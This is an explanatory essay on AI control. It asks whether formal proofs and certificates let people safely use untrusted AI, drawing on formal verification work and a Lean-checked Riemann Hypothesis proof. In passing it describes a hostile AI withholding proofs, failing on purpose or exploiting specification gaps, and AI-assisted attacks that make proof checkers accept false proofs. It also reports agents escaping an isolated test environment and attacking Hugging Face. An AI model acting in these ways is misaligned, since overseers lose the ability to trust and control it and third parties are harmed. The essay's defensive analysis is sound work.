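# Whether machine-checkable outputs make controlling untrusted AI much easier

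## What is an untrusted AI, and what is a machine-checkable output?

An untrusted AI is an AI system whose user does not assume that it is honest or has good aims, so its work must be safe to use even if the system is trying to mislead. AI safety researchers use "control" to mean getting useful work out of such a system while preventing serious harm, whatever its aims. A machine-checkable output comes with evidence, usually a formal proof, that a program can accept or reject mechanically. The standard example is a theorem with every step of its proof written in a formal language. Another is a computer program with a proof that it behaves as required. Some researchers believe that control becomes much easier if the AI must provide such evidence with its work. The techniques come from formal verification, a branch of computer science whose researchers have spent decades proving properties of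 hardware and software, mostly without AI in mind.

### Why use an AI that nobody can vouch for?

Nobody currently knows how to confirm an AI system's aims before using it, which is why people might use a system they do not trust. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, or give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. One reason is that training optimises a mathematical objective that captures only some of what the developer wants. Testing afterwards is of limited help because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model with bad aims might produce the same test results as one with good aims. Competition also discourages longer testing, since a company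 that delays a release to test more risks losing customers to one that does not.

None of this is evidence that a given model means harm, but developers have no dependable way to rule that out, and models are already writing a lot of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged that May. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company cautions that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but line counts are a fair measure of the burden of review, since somebody has to read the code.

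People seem to be reading code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines code review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with visible AI use, and to 46% on the rest. The second group probably contains AI-written code too, because the method only detects AI use that leaves a trace. Comments are a rough measure of attention, but that probably doesn't explain all of a fall of more than half.

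*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision also scales badly when a system works outside the reviewer's expertise. A reviewer who knows less than the system will catch slips but may miss errors it made on purpose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that a review of the finished output does not detect. Developers increasingly give the reviewing to a second AI, but the user then has to vouch for both systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.

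### A small example, worked in full

A machine-checkable output offers a different way out, which is easiest to see in a case small enough to do by hand. Take two facts, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions on them:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Logicians call each condition a clause, and a clause holds if at least one of its parts is true. These four clauses cannot all hold at once, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses them to illustrate how a program can check that answer.

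If the answer were yes, one example would be enough to prove it. Without clause 4, for instance, "x true, y true" satisfies the other three clauses, which is easy to check. No single example can prove a "no", but here one can try all four combinations and find that each breaks one clause. The number of combinations doubles with every additional fact, so a hundred facts give more than 10^30, and industrial problems can have many thousands of facts. The programs that decide such questions, called SAT solvers (SAT is short for satisfiability), use search methods that avoid most of that work. These methods make the solvers large and complicated, and their only output may be the word "unsatisfiable".

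A certificate replaces the bare word with a record of the reasoning, which a much simpler program can check. For the four clauses it has two steps, numbered on from the clauses themselves:

| Step | New clause | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

To check a step, the program assumes the new clause is false and goes through the hint's clauses in order. Each clause before the last must have exactly one undecided part and all its other parts false, so the undecided part has to be true. Every part of the last clause must already be false. If these conditions hold, the assumption has led to a contradiction, and the program adds the new clause to its list.

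For step 5, suppose that x is false. Then clause 1, "x or y", holds only if y is true. But that makes both parts of clause 2, "x or not y", false. So x must be true, and "x" becomes clause 5 in the list.

Step 6 adds the empty clause, which has no parts and so can never be true. This step requires no supposition. Clause 5 makes x true. Clause 3, "not x or y", then makes y true, which makes both parts of clause 4 false. The contradiction follows from the clauses alone, so no values of x and y can satisfy all four original clauses.

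The checker never had to choose anything, try an alternative or go back. All the ingenuity went into finding the two steps and their hints, and it does not matter who found them or why. Suppose a dishonest author claimed that clauses 1 to 3 already contradict each other. Step 5 would still pass. At step 6, with the hint 5, 3, the checker would make x and y true, run out of clauses without reaching a contradiction, and reject the step. No other hint would work, because the claim is false. An honest author can fail too. If the hint for step 6 listed 3 and 4 but left out 5, the checker would reject the step even though the claim is true. Such a rejection loses some useful work but does no other damage.

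Real certificates can be enormous (one in Philipp's test set is 4.6 gigabytes), so checking them can be slow even though it is mechanical. Finding a proof is still a different kind of task from checking one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains the difference in terms of search. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the maximum length allowed, while the time needed to verify a given string is roughly proportional to its length. The paper's example of a checker is the one for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, which needs about 300 lines of Python.

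### The terms

The statement is the formal sentence that somebody proves. In the example, it is "no values of x and y make clauses 1 to 4 true together", and the checker certifies only this sentence. The checker's result is the same whether x stands for an open valve or an unpaid invoice. A specification is a statement that defines how a program or system must behave. For a program that sorts lists, it might require that for every input list, the output is in ascending order and contains the same items, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

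A proof is a series of steps that ends in the statement being proved, with each step following from previous ones by fixed rules. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows. The certificate above is a proof in a format that suits a very simple checker. More generally, a certificate is any record of reasoning that a solver or an AI outputs so that a simpler program can check its answer.

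A soundness bug is a defect that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. If the checker in the example did not test that the last clause in the hint has only false parts, it would accept the dishonest claim about clauses 1 to 3. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what its user thinks it means. Besides the checker, it includes the code that reads the clauses from a file, the compiler that turned the checker into machine instructions, the hardware and, importantly, the statement being proved. The solver that found the certificate is outside the trusted base, and so is an AI that does the same job, which is why the arrangement appeals to people who worry about AI.

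### Proof assistants and program verifiers

Few interesting statements reduce to a handful of clauses, so for general mathematics, and for much software, people use a proof assistant, a program in which they can write definitions, statements and proofs in one formal language. The best known are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle. Each contains a lot of code that helps the user find proofs and fills in tedious steps, but a small core, called the kernel, does the final checking. If the kernel is sound, a mistake in the helper code should lead to a failed proof rather than a false theorem.

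*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration that used machine-checkable proofs to combine work from people who had no particular reason to rely on each other. Many volunteers and automated tools contributed to settling 22,028,942 questions of the form "does this algebraic law imply that one?" In earlier mass collaborations, human moderators had reviewed the contributions, which could not have worked for twenty-two million claims. Here every answer had to come as a proof or refutation in Lean. The hardest case took several months to establish and formalise, and its proof runs to just over 4,000 lines of Lean, but accepting it required no judgement about who had written which line.

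Program verifiers include Verus, which checks programs written in the language Rust, and Dafny, a programming language with verification built in. The user writes the program and its specification, along with hints such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. As Philipp describes it, Verus translates all this into queries for z3, an automated solver that handles arithmetic and other theories as well as true-or-false clauses. Each query tests whether the program could break some part of its specification. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, Verus accepts the program.

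In Verus, the z3 solver does much of the work a person would otherwise do in a proof assistant. But when z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning it found no counterexample, there is nothing to inspect, and Verus ordinarily accepts the result without a certificate. The trusted base therefore includes both the solver and the translation into queries, which are large pieces of software in which soundness bugs have been found. So "verified" can mean either that a small kernel has checked a proof or that a large solver has reported finding no counterexample.

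### Which outputs can come with such evidence?

A machine can check a theorem, or a program whose specification someone has managed to write down. It can also check some answers that do not look mathematical at first, such as the claim that no cheaper configuration of a network meets a given list of requirements, as long as the costs and requirements are stated formally.

A program cannot check a strategy memo, at least not in a way that would settle whether to follow it, because there is no agreed formal sentence whose truth would make the advice good. An experimental finding is only partly checkable. A program can confirm that the reported average follows from the recorded data, but it cannot tell from the data file alone whether the data came from the experiment in the write-up, or whether that experiment measured what its author claims.

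When software comes from an untrusted author, passing tests is much weaker evidence than a proof. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. Any realistic set of tests covers a tiny fraction of them, so the author could write a program that behaves well on every input except one that the tests are unlikely to include. A proof that the program meets its specification for every input covers that one too, but only for the properties in the specification. If the specification describes the result but not the running time, the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the running time. Tests have the advantage of running the actual program on an actual machine, whereas a proof is about a mathematical description of both.

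### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a checker that people need not take on faith is older than modern AI. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, a project to write mathematics in a language that a computer could check line by line. Later authors named a criterion for proof assistants after him. Under this criterion, a proof assistant may use complicated software to find a proof, but it should produce a complete proof that a small, independent program can check. Anyone who doubts the original software can then write their own checker.

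In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula applied similar thinking to programs from unknown suppliers, in a scheme called proof-carrying code. The computer that will run a program first specifies its safety rules. The supplier then sends the program with a proof that it obeys those rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so it does not need to know who the supplier is. Early uses concerned fairly modest properties such as type safety, which prevents a program from, for example, treating an ordinary number as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro, who credit the idea to Necula's 1998 thesis, proposed treating a powerful AI as the supplier and requiring it to prove that the actions it recommends are safe. They argued that the recipient could check those proofs whatever the aims of the system that produced them.

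## Why might checkable outputs make control easier?

The argument for checkable outputs is short:

1. A sound checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.
2. Whether a step follows depends only on the symbols in the proof, so the author's identity and motives make no difference.
3. So when a sound checker accepts a proof, the statement holds, even if the author is hostile.

The second premise is the important one for control. Most evidence about the quality of a piece of work gets weaker if the author might be trying to deceive. A clear explanation may be meant to mislead, and a good test result might only show that the author knew what the tests were. But a valid proof is equally good evidence no matter who wrote it. If an attacker tampers with both a program and its safety proof, the check will usually fail. If it still passes, the altered program also obeys the safety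 rules.

Checking a proof can also take the recipient little time. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried proof-carrying code on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system. The proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filter then ran without further safety checks, making it faster than filters that relied on the protections available at the time. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs, which people now hope to hand over to AI.

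A checked proof establishes only that its statement is true, so the user needs to control the statement. Otherwise, the AI might prove something trivial. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the manual for the Lean proof assistant (the Lean Language Reference), classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and gives a procedure for high-risk cases. The user writes the statement in a separate file that the AI cannot edit. A tool then builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, replays it through one or more checkers, and confirms that it proves the statement in the user's file. The manual treats what that statement means as a separate question, which checking the proof cannot answer.

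### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this argument to AI systems far more capable than people. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so the guarantee would not weaken as AI improves. Human review becomes less reliable as AI improves, because a more capable system is better at producing errors that people overlook.

One proposal divides producing verified software into four jobs: discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Humans write the specification with help from AI, and the AI may not write the proof checker. Untrusted systems can do much of the rest.

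The proposal also covers dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesis machines, which would run only if they received a proof that the requested job obeyed their safety rules. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce such rules partly because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who would otherwise decide. A proof checker checks only the proof in a submission, so persuasive writing has no effect on it.

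Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily. They propose using neural networks to discover algorithms, then deploying ordinary code that implements them. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy demonstration. He and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and an automated method extracted Python code from it. They then used Dafny to prove that the extracted algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. However, most tasks people give neural networks lack a specification as precise as the one for addition.

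In a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) used "vericoding" to mean that a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. AI systems succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When the AI only had to prove existing code correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark also conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. He was still pursuing this in September 2026, when he called it the ultimate challenge for research into how neural networks work in *Neural network interpretability* (Tegmark, 2026).

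In the 2025 talk, Tegmark repeats that a proof checker needs only 300 lines of Python. That figure comes from Metamath and does not fit well with his success rates, because the AI systems did best in Dafny, which relies on a large automated solver, and worst in Lean, which does have a small kernel. The rates are also about a year old, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from programs to individual answers. In its scheme, an AI returns each answer with a proof that the answer complies with published rules, given a set of signed inputs. The scheme does not check whether the inputs are authentic or the formal rules are correct. In a tax calculation, one of the paper's examples, entering a false salary would produce a valid proof of the wrong tax bill.

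### What a reviewer no longer has to do

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes groups of AI agents left to do theoretical research for several weeks. The agents produced so much that the two researchers estimate a full review would take them months. Machine-checked proofs were the exception, because for those "nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker".

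Checking outputs by machine removes several problems that make untrusted AI hard to supervise. Reviewers don't need to work out the AI's goals or whether it reports its actual reasoning. They don't need to follow the proof either, which matters if the AI knows more about the subject than any available reviewer.

The reviewer also has much less to read. As Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, a statement and the definitions it uses are usually far shorter than the proof. The 4,000-line proof in the Equational Theories Project, for example, answered a question that fits on one line. Review effort grows with the length of the statement and its definitions, so an AI that submits a proof ten times as long as necessary wastes computer time but gives the reviewer nothing more to read. The saving is smaller when the specification is long, as it may be for large software.

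Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, notes that a legible proof can reveal a wrong definition, because the steps then do not follow the reasoning a reader expects. People who read only the statement lose this second chance to notice a mistake in it.

### Why a "yes" is easier to trust than a "no"

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, state the argument mathematically and show where it stops working. They start by distinguishing claims that one example can settle from claims about all cases.

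"This program has a security hole" is a claim of the first type, because a single input that breaks the program proves it. "This sentence has a proof" is another, because you can show the proof to anyone who doubts it. Logicians write such a claim as ∃w R(a, w), which means that some candidate w passes the check R for the problem a. They call the claim a Σ1 (sigma-one) statement and w its witness.

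"This program has no security hole" is a claim about every input and every length of run. It has the form ∀w R(a, w), meaning that every w passes the check, which logicians call Π1 (pi-one). Each passed test settles only one case, so a finite list of them can't establish the claim unless somebody knows that the list covers every case. Attackers have an easier job than defenders because they need to find only one case that fails the check.

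Kang and Kim then consider a loop in which a proposer, such as an AI, suggests candidates and a checker tests them one at a time. The loop answers "yes" as soon as a candidate passes, and "no" if none passes within the allowed number of attempts. They state in Proposition 1 that a "yes" is always correct, whatever method the proposer uses, and that anyone can recheck the successful candidate.

It also says that if the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, the loop will answer "no" on infinitely many problems that do have a solution. "Does this sentence have a proof?" is undecidable in any consistent theory with explicitly listed rules and enough arithmetic, a result that goes back to Alonzo Church in 1936.

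If the loop's "no" were wrong on only finitely many problems, somebody could put those problems in a table and change the loop to answer "yes" to each of them. The changed loop would then always be right, so it would decide an undecidable question, which is impossible. This proof doesn't depend on how good the proposer is, so it applies both to a program that tries every string in order and to a model trained on every proof ever written.

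Infinitely many cases can still be rare, and a better proposer will find more of the solutions that people care about within the same budget. But users have a simpler reason to doubt a "no" from an untrusted AI, which may have found a proof and withheld it. The user sees the same run of failed attempts whether no proof exists, the search was too short, or the AI failed on purpose.

So a user should pose the question so that they act on a "yes". For safety, they can ask for a proof. "This program is safe" is a claim about all cases, but "there is a proof that this program is safe" needs only one witness, the proof itself, which an untrusted AI can supply. If the user instead asks the AI to look for security holes and it reports none, they are relying on a "no".

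A missing proof is also weaker evidence of danger than Tegmark and Omohundro's paper might suggest. They argue that because real computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This may be right in principle, since every state could be checked. But as Kang and Kim observe, a machine with n bits of memory can have 2^n states, and real machines have billions of bits, so a proof may exist that nobody could write down. Refusing to run a program without a proof is still reasonable, but it will exclude some safe programs.

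### How can a finite proof cover every run?

A safety proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that stays true throughout every run. For example, suppose a program has a counter that starts at 0. At each step, the program either adds 6 or subtracts 4, depending on the input, and something dangerous happens if the counter ever reaches 7. The program can run forever, so there are infinitely many possible runs.

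The invariant "the counter is even" settles the matter in three checks:

- The counter starts at 0, which is even.
- Adding 6 to an even number or subtracting 4 from it gives another even number.
- 7 is odd, so a counter that is always even never reaches it.

If the property holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds after any number of steps. Each check covers only one state or one step, so nobody has to follow a whole run. If a programmer later added an instruction to add 3, the check on steps would fail immediately, even if no test had ever used the new instruction.

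The hard part is finding a suitable invariant, and an untrusted AI can do that. A property that is false at the start, or that some step makes false, fails the checks. A property that is true but useless, such as "the counter is a whole number", fails the third check because it does not rule out 7.

Kang and Kim note that existing verified software works this way, and that proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would too, with a world model added to the specification and the verifier. Because the search for a proof may fail, they recommend building a system containing AI agents so that its safety is proved before deployment, rather than building it first and hoping to find a proof afterwards.

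### What does an accepted safety proof still depend on?

Philipp sums up the approach's limits: "zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it". Kang and Kim identify four conditions that must all hold before an accepted safety proof guarantees anything about a real system, none of which the proof itself can establish.

**The checker must be sound.** *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* argues that a checker for untrusted proofs should be small, simple and readable, because a bug in it can be a security hole in the whole system. Real checkers do have bugs. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed some in its proof-checking kernel that AI systems had helped to find.

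**The theory must be consistent.** The theory, meaning the axioms and rules that the proof uses, is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A consistent theory with basic arithmetic cannot prove a false all-cases safety claim. If the claim were false, some particular finite run would end in a violation. The theory can prove what happens in any such run, so it would prove both that the violation occurs and that it doesn't, which would make it inconsistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this must remain an assumption. It is probably the least worrying of the four, because every proof in the theory shares it and logicians have studied the question for a century.

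**The definitions must be adequate.** A program can meet its formal safety specification while doing something that everyone would call unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro think it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Paulson is less confident, complaining that people have often formalised security models and protocols in dubious ways that favour the result they wanted.

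**The model must fit the deployed system.** The proof is about a mathematical model of the system, and the real system may be able to do things the model leaves out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through a component for downloading software packages. According to Kang and Kim, tests of the environment had treated the component as if it could only fetch packages, but agents could also make it send other requests. A safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

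Mathematicians can mostly ignore the fourth condition, that the model fits reality, because their theorems don't have to describe a real system. Safety claims about real systems depend on all four conditions. The first three can be the same for many proofs, but somebody has to check the fourth for each system.

### Review and checking compared, with invented numbers

Whether machine checking beats human review depends largely on how often specifications are wrong and how often reviewers miss faults. As an invented example, suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them are faulty, and human reviewers catch 90% of the faulty ones. The reviewers would miss 10 of the 100 faulty outputs.

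Now suppose that every output must come with a proof, and that the checker and the model are sound. Of 50 specifications, each governing 200 outputs, 2% have a gap that lets faulty outputs pass. That is one specification on average, which leaves 200 outputs exposed. If the AI does not know about the gap, about 1% of these will be faulty as usual, so 2 faulty outputs get through. If the AI knows about the gap and wants to cause harm, it could make all 200 faulty.

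Comparing the 10 with the 200 would be unfair, because the 10 applies to an AI that makes accidental mistakes and the 200 applies to a hostile one. A hostile AI could exploit human reviewers too. If it knew of a fault that they always overlook, it could put that fault in every output.

| Faulty outputs accepted (invented numbers) | Human review | Proof checking |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes accidental mistakes | 10 | about 2 |
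| The AI knows of a gap and exploits it | up to 10,000 | up to 200 |

For accidental mistakes, the comparison assumes that reviewers miss 10% of the 100 faults and that wrong specifications let through 2%. If 10% of specifications were wrong, the two methods would do equally well. The 10% figure is generous to reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. At that rate, 67 to 75 of the 100 faults would get past review, although reviewing a manuscript is not the same as reviewing code. The 2% figure for specifications is a guess, and the case for checking depends heavily on it.

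Proof checking also makes the errors less independent. When reviewers make unrelated mistakes, the faults they miss are scattered, but faults that pass a wrong specification have a common cause, and an AI could exploit them together. If the specifications go wrong independently, there is a 36% chance that all 50 are right and no outputs are exposed, and a 26% chance that two or more are wrong, which exposes at least 400 outputs. The common cause also makes repair easier. Once somebody corrects a specification, the AI must supply new proofs for all 200 outputs checked against it, and it can't do so for any that violate the corrected version. A soundness bug in the checker would be worse, because it could expose all 10,000 outputs at once.

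## What did the machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis show?

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that no human had read in full. The hypothesis was perhaps the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had found the proof with an unreleased version of the company's Claude model. He released the proof on 20 November, and the next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, certified that it was correct.

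In 1859, Bernhard Riemann posed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which for any s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …, and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians have also proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis or a generalised version of it.

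Alpöge's proof is a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a conventional proof, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises the note. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In a footnote, Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered Claude's parts of the argument. He relied on an AI's summary to describe them and warns that the description "might make zero sense".

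Neither the footnote nor the timing affects whether a Lean proof is valid. A journal would probably have returned an ordinary paper with that footnote, and the timing would have made readers suspicious, because Anthropic had gone public the same week.

### What people checked

On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The communities' joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full, follows his list. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorse the joint statement. Buzzard can't have chosen the questions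 to suit this proof, because Alpöge dates the decisive step to 15 November.

Before the proof, Mathlib already contained a one-line definition called RiemannHypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), which appeared 20 months before the proof, describes the project that produced a formal statement of the hypothesis. The definition requires every complex number s where the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. It excludes 1 because every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.

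Even a one-line statement can be wrong if the definitions it uses are wrong, and the main one here is the definition of the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is complex-differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so a reviewer who doubts the definition can read two short theorems instead of working through its details. Loeffler and Stoll's project also included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes, and that proof would have been hard to complete with faulty definitions.

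**Compiling the code.** Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file, which contains the definitions, statements and proof steps as plain data. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who kept a public log of his checks, rebuilt the library on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that his 61.5-billion-byte file matched theirs byte for byte. Isolating the machine would matter if the library's author were hostile, because Lean source code can run programs on the computer that compiles it and could therefore attack that computer.

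The export file contains no executable code, so the checkers could work from it without running any code hidden in the source. Hidden code might still have altered the file while Lean was producing it, but an altered file would have had to pass the same checks.

A library of 17 million lines could contain a second definition with a familiar name, or notation that changes what a familiar symbol means. The final theorem would then look right but mean something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, compared that file with Alpöge's theorem and found the same statement in both.

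Lean also lets an author declare any statement to be an axiom, including the Riemann Hypothesis itself, and then "prove" it in one step. Sutherland found that the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. If the author had assumed the hypothesis or left a gap to fill in later, the check would have shown an additional axiom.

Several separately written programs checked the proof. Sutherland's run of one of them, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, and his run of con-leche took just over three. A third, lean4lean, initially stopped on five of the 175,187 modules because they exceeded its limit on computing steps, but passed them once he raised the limit. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent.

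The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had passed the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that this check was still running in Sutherland's log on 22 November. Other volunteers may have finished it before he did. The discrepancy matters little, because the kernel had already accepted each module separately and other checkers had accepted the whole file.

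All this took about a day. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took from 2003 to 2014. Most of those eleven years went into writing the argument in formal language. Alpöge's proof was already written in formal language before anyone else saw it.

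### What nobody has certified

The joint statement covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. That theorem also passed Sutherland's checks, so its proof seems equally sound, but the communities have not vouched that its formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the generalised hypothesis. This matters because many conditional theorems assume a generalised version. Some assume it for wider classes of functions, which Alpöge's theorem does not cover.

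Nobody has certified the explanation either. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Mathematicians don't need to know anything about Alpöge's method to conclude that theorems conditional on the classical hypothesis now hold without that condition. But those who hope to apply the method to another problem learn very little from the fact that a checker accepted the proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said he was "super excited" by the result and found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

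The Clay Mathematics Institute set up a $1 million prize for a solution in 2000 and has always required more than a correct proof. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* says that under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying journal, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance among mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize, and that by December no journal had published a complete account that people can read. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

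### OpenAI's catalogue and the Stacks Project

Mathematicians have been slower to settle some other AI results. In October 2026, OpenAI published a catalogue of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. It contained 722 manuscripts at release, though the accompanying description of 9 October listed 719. Kang and Kim report that many, but not all, come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warns that some results without them may have problems. To check the several hundred manuscripts without Lean proofs, readers have to follow the arguments of an AI that may know more than they do.

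A Lean file is not enough by itself to establish a claim either. One entry in the catalogue is the claim that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis. OpenAI supplied Lean code for it but listed its review status as "unchecked". Alpöge's theorem implies this claim, because if every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, none has real part above 7/8. So mathematicians can now rely on the claim even if OpenAI's proof is flawed. Before 20 November, they would first have had to check OpenAI's file in roughly the way Buzzard's questions require.

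In November, the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is nearly as long as Alpöge's library, but harder to review. Alpöge's 17 million lines lead to a theorem whose wording people had settled in advance, so reviewers can ignore almost everything else. In the Stacks Project, the definitions and theorems are themselves the product, and reviewers need to check that the agents translated them correctly from the book.

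Lean can confirm that each formal theorem follows from the formal definitions, but a person or another AI has to judge whether each definition matches the one in the book, and the project has thousands of pages of definitions. The links between results offer some protection, since a wrong definition will often make a later theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. That protection is weaker if the same agents also translate the later theorem, because they can adjust its wording until they can prove it. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, said that the team wanted "the definitions to not fight with each other", but definitions can be consistent with each other and still differ from those in the book.

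### How much of this carries over to an untrusted AI?

The Riemann case is good evidence that machine-checkable outputs make untrusted AI much easier to control. People accepted an enormous AI-written proof within a day without relying on Claude's honesty or competence. They also took precautions that make sense only if the author might be hostile, such as checking an inert file and writing the statement separately.

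The Riemann Hypothesis was also about as favourable a case as one could design. Mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century, experts had stated it in Lean before there was a proof to judge, and Claude had no influence over the wording. A company that asks an AI for a new payment system, with a proof that it works, has no existing formal statement of what "works" means. Someone has to write one, probably with help from an AI. It will be much longer than the one-line statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and it will have to describe real customers, banks and networks rather than only numbers.

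The proof also received unusual expert attention, although that may matter less than it seems. Dozens of people compiled the library because it was the Riemann Hypothesis, and they wouldn't do the same for routine software. But most of them were repeating the same checks. One isolated rebuild, one comparison with the agreed statement and two or three independent checkers would have given nearly the same assurance, and a company could run all of these automatically on every output. It could not so easily automate the work that number theorists had already put into Mathlib's definitions, over several years and for their own purposes.

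The case provides the least evidence about deception. There is no sign that Alpöge or Claude wanted to mislead anyone, and the theorem is almost certainly true. Sutherland put the chance that something was amiss at "approximately zero". Accepting one honest proof shows that the procedure can handle a proof of this size, which was not obvious beforehand, but not how often it would accept a false proof from an author who had spent months looking for a flaw in the checkers. Measuring that requires people or AI systems to attack the checkers and see whether they accept false proofs.

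## Can the proof checker itself be trusted?

Several people used AI to attack proof checkers in 2026 and got some to accept invalid proofs. Attackers usually try to prove "False", a statement defined so that no valid proof of it should exist. Because anything follows from a contradiction, an attacker who gets a checker to accept a proof of False can also get it to accept a proof of any other statement, including that a dangerous program is safe.

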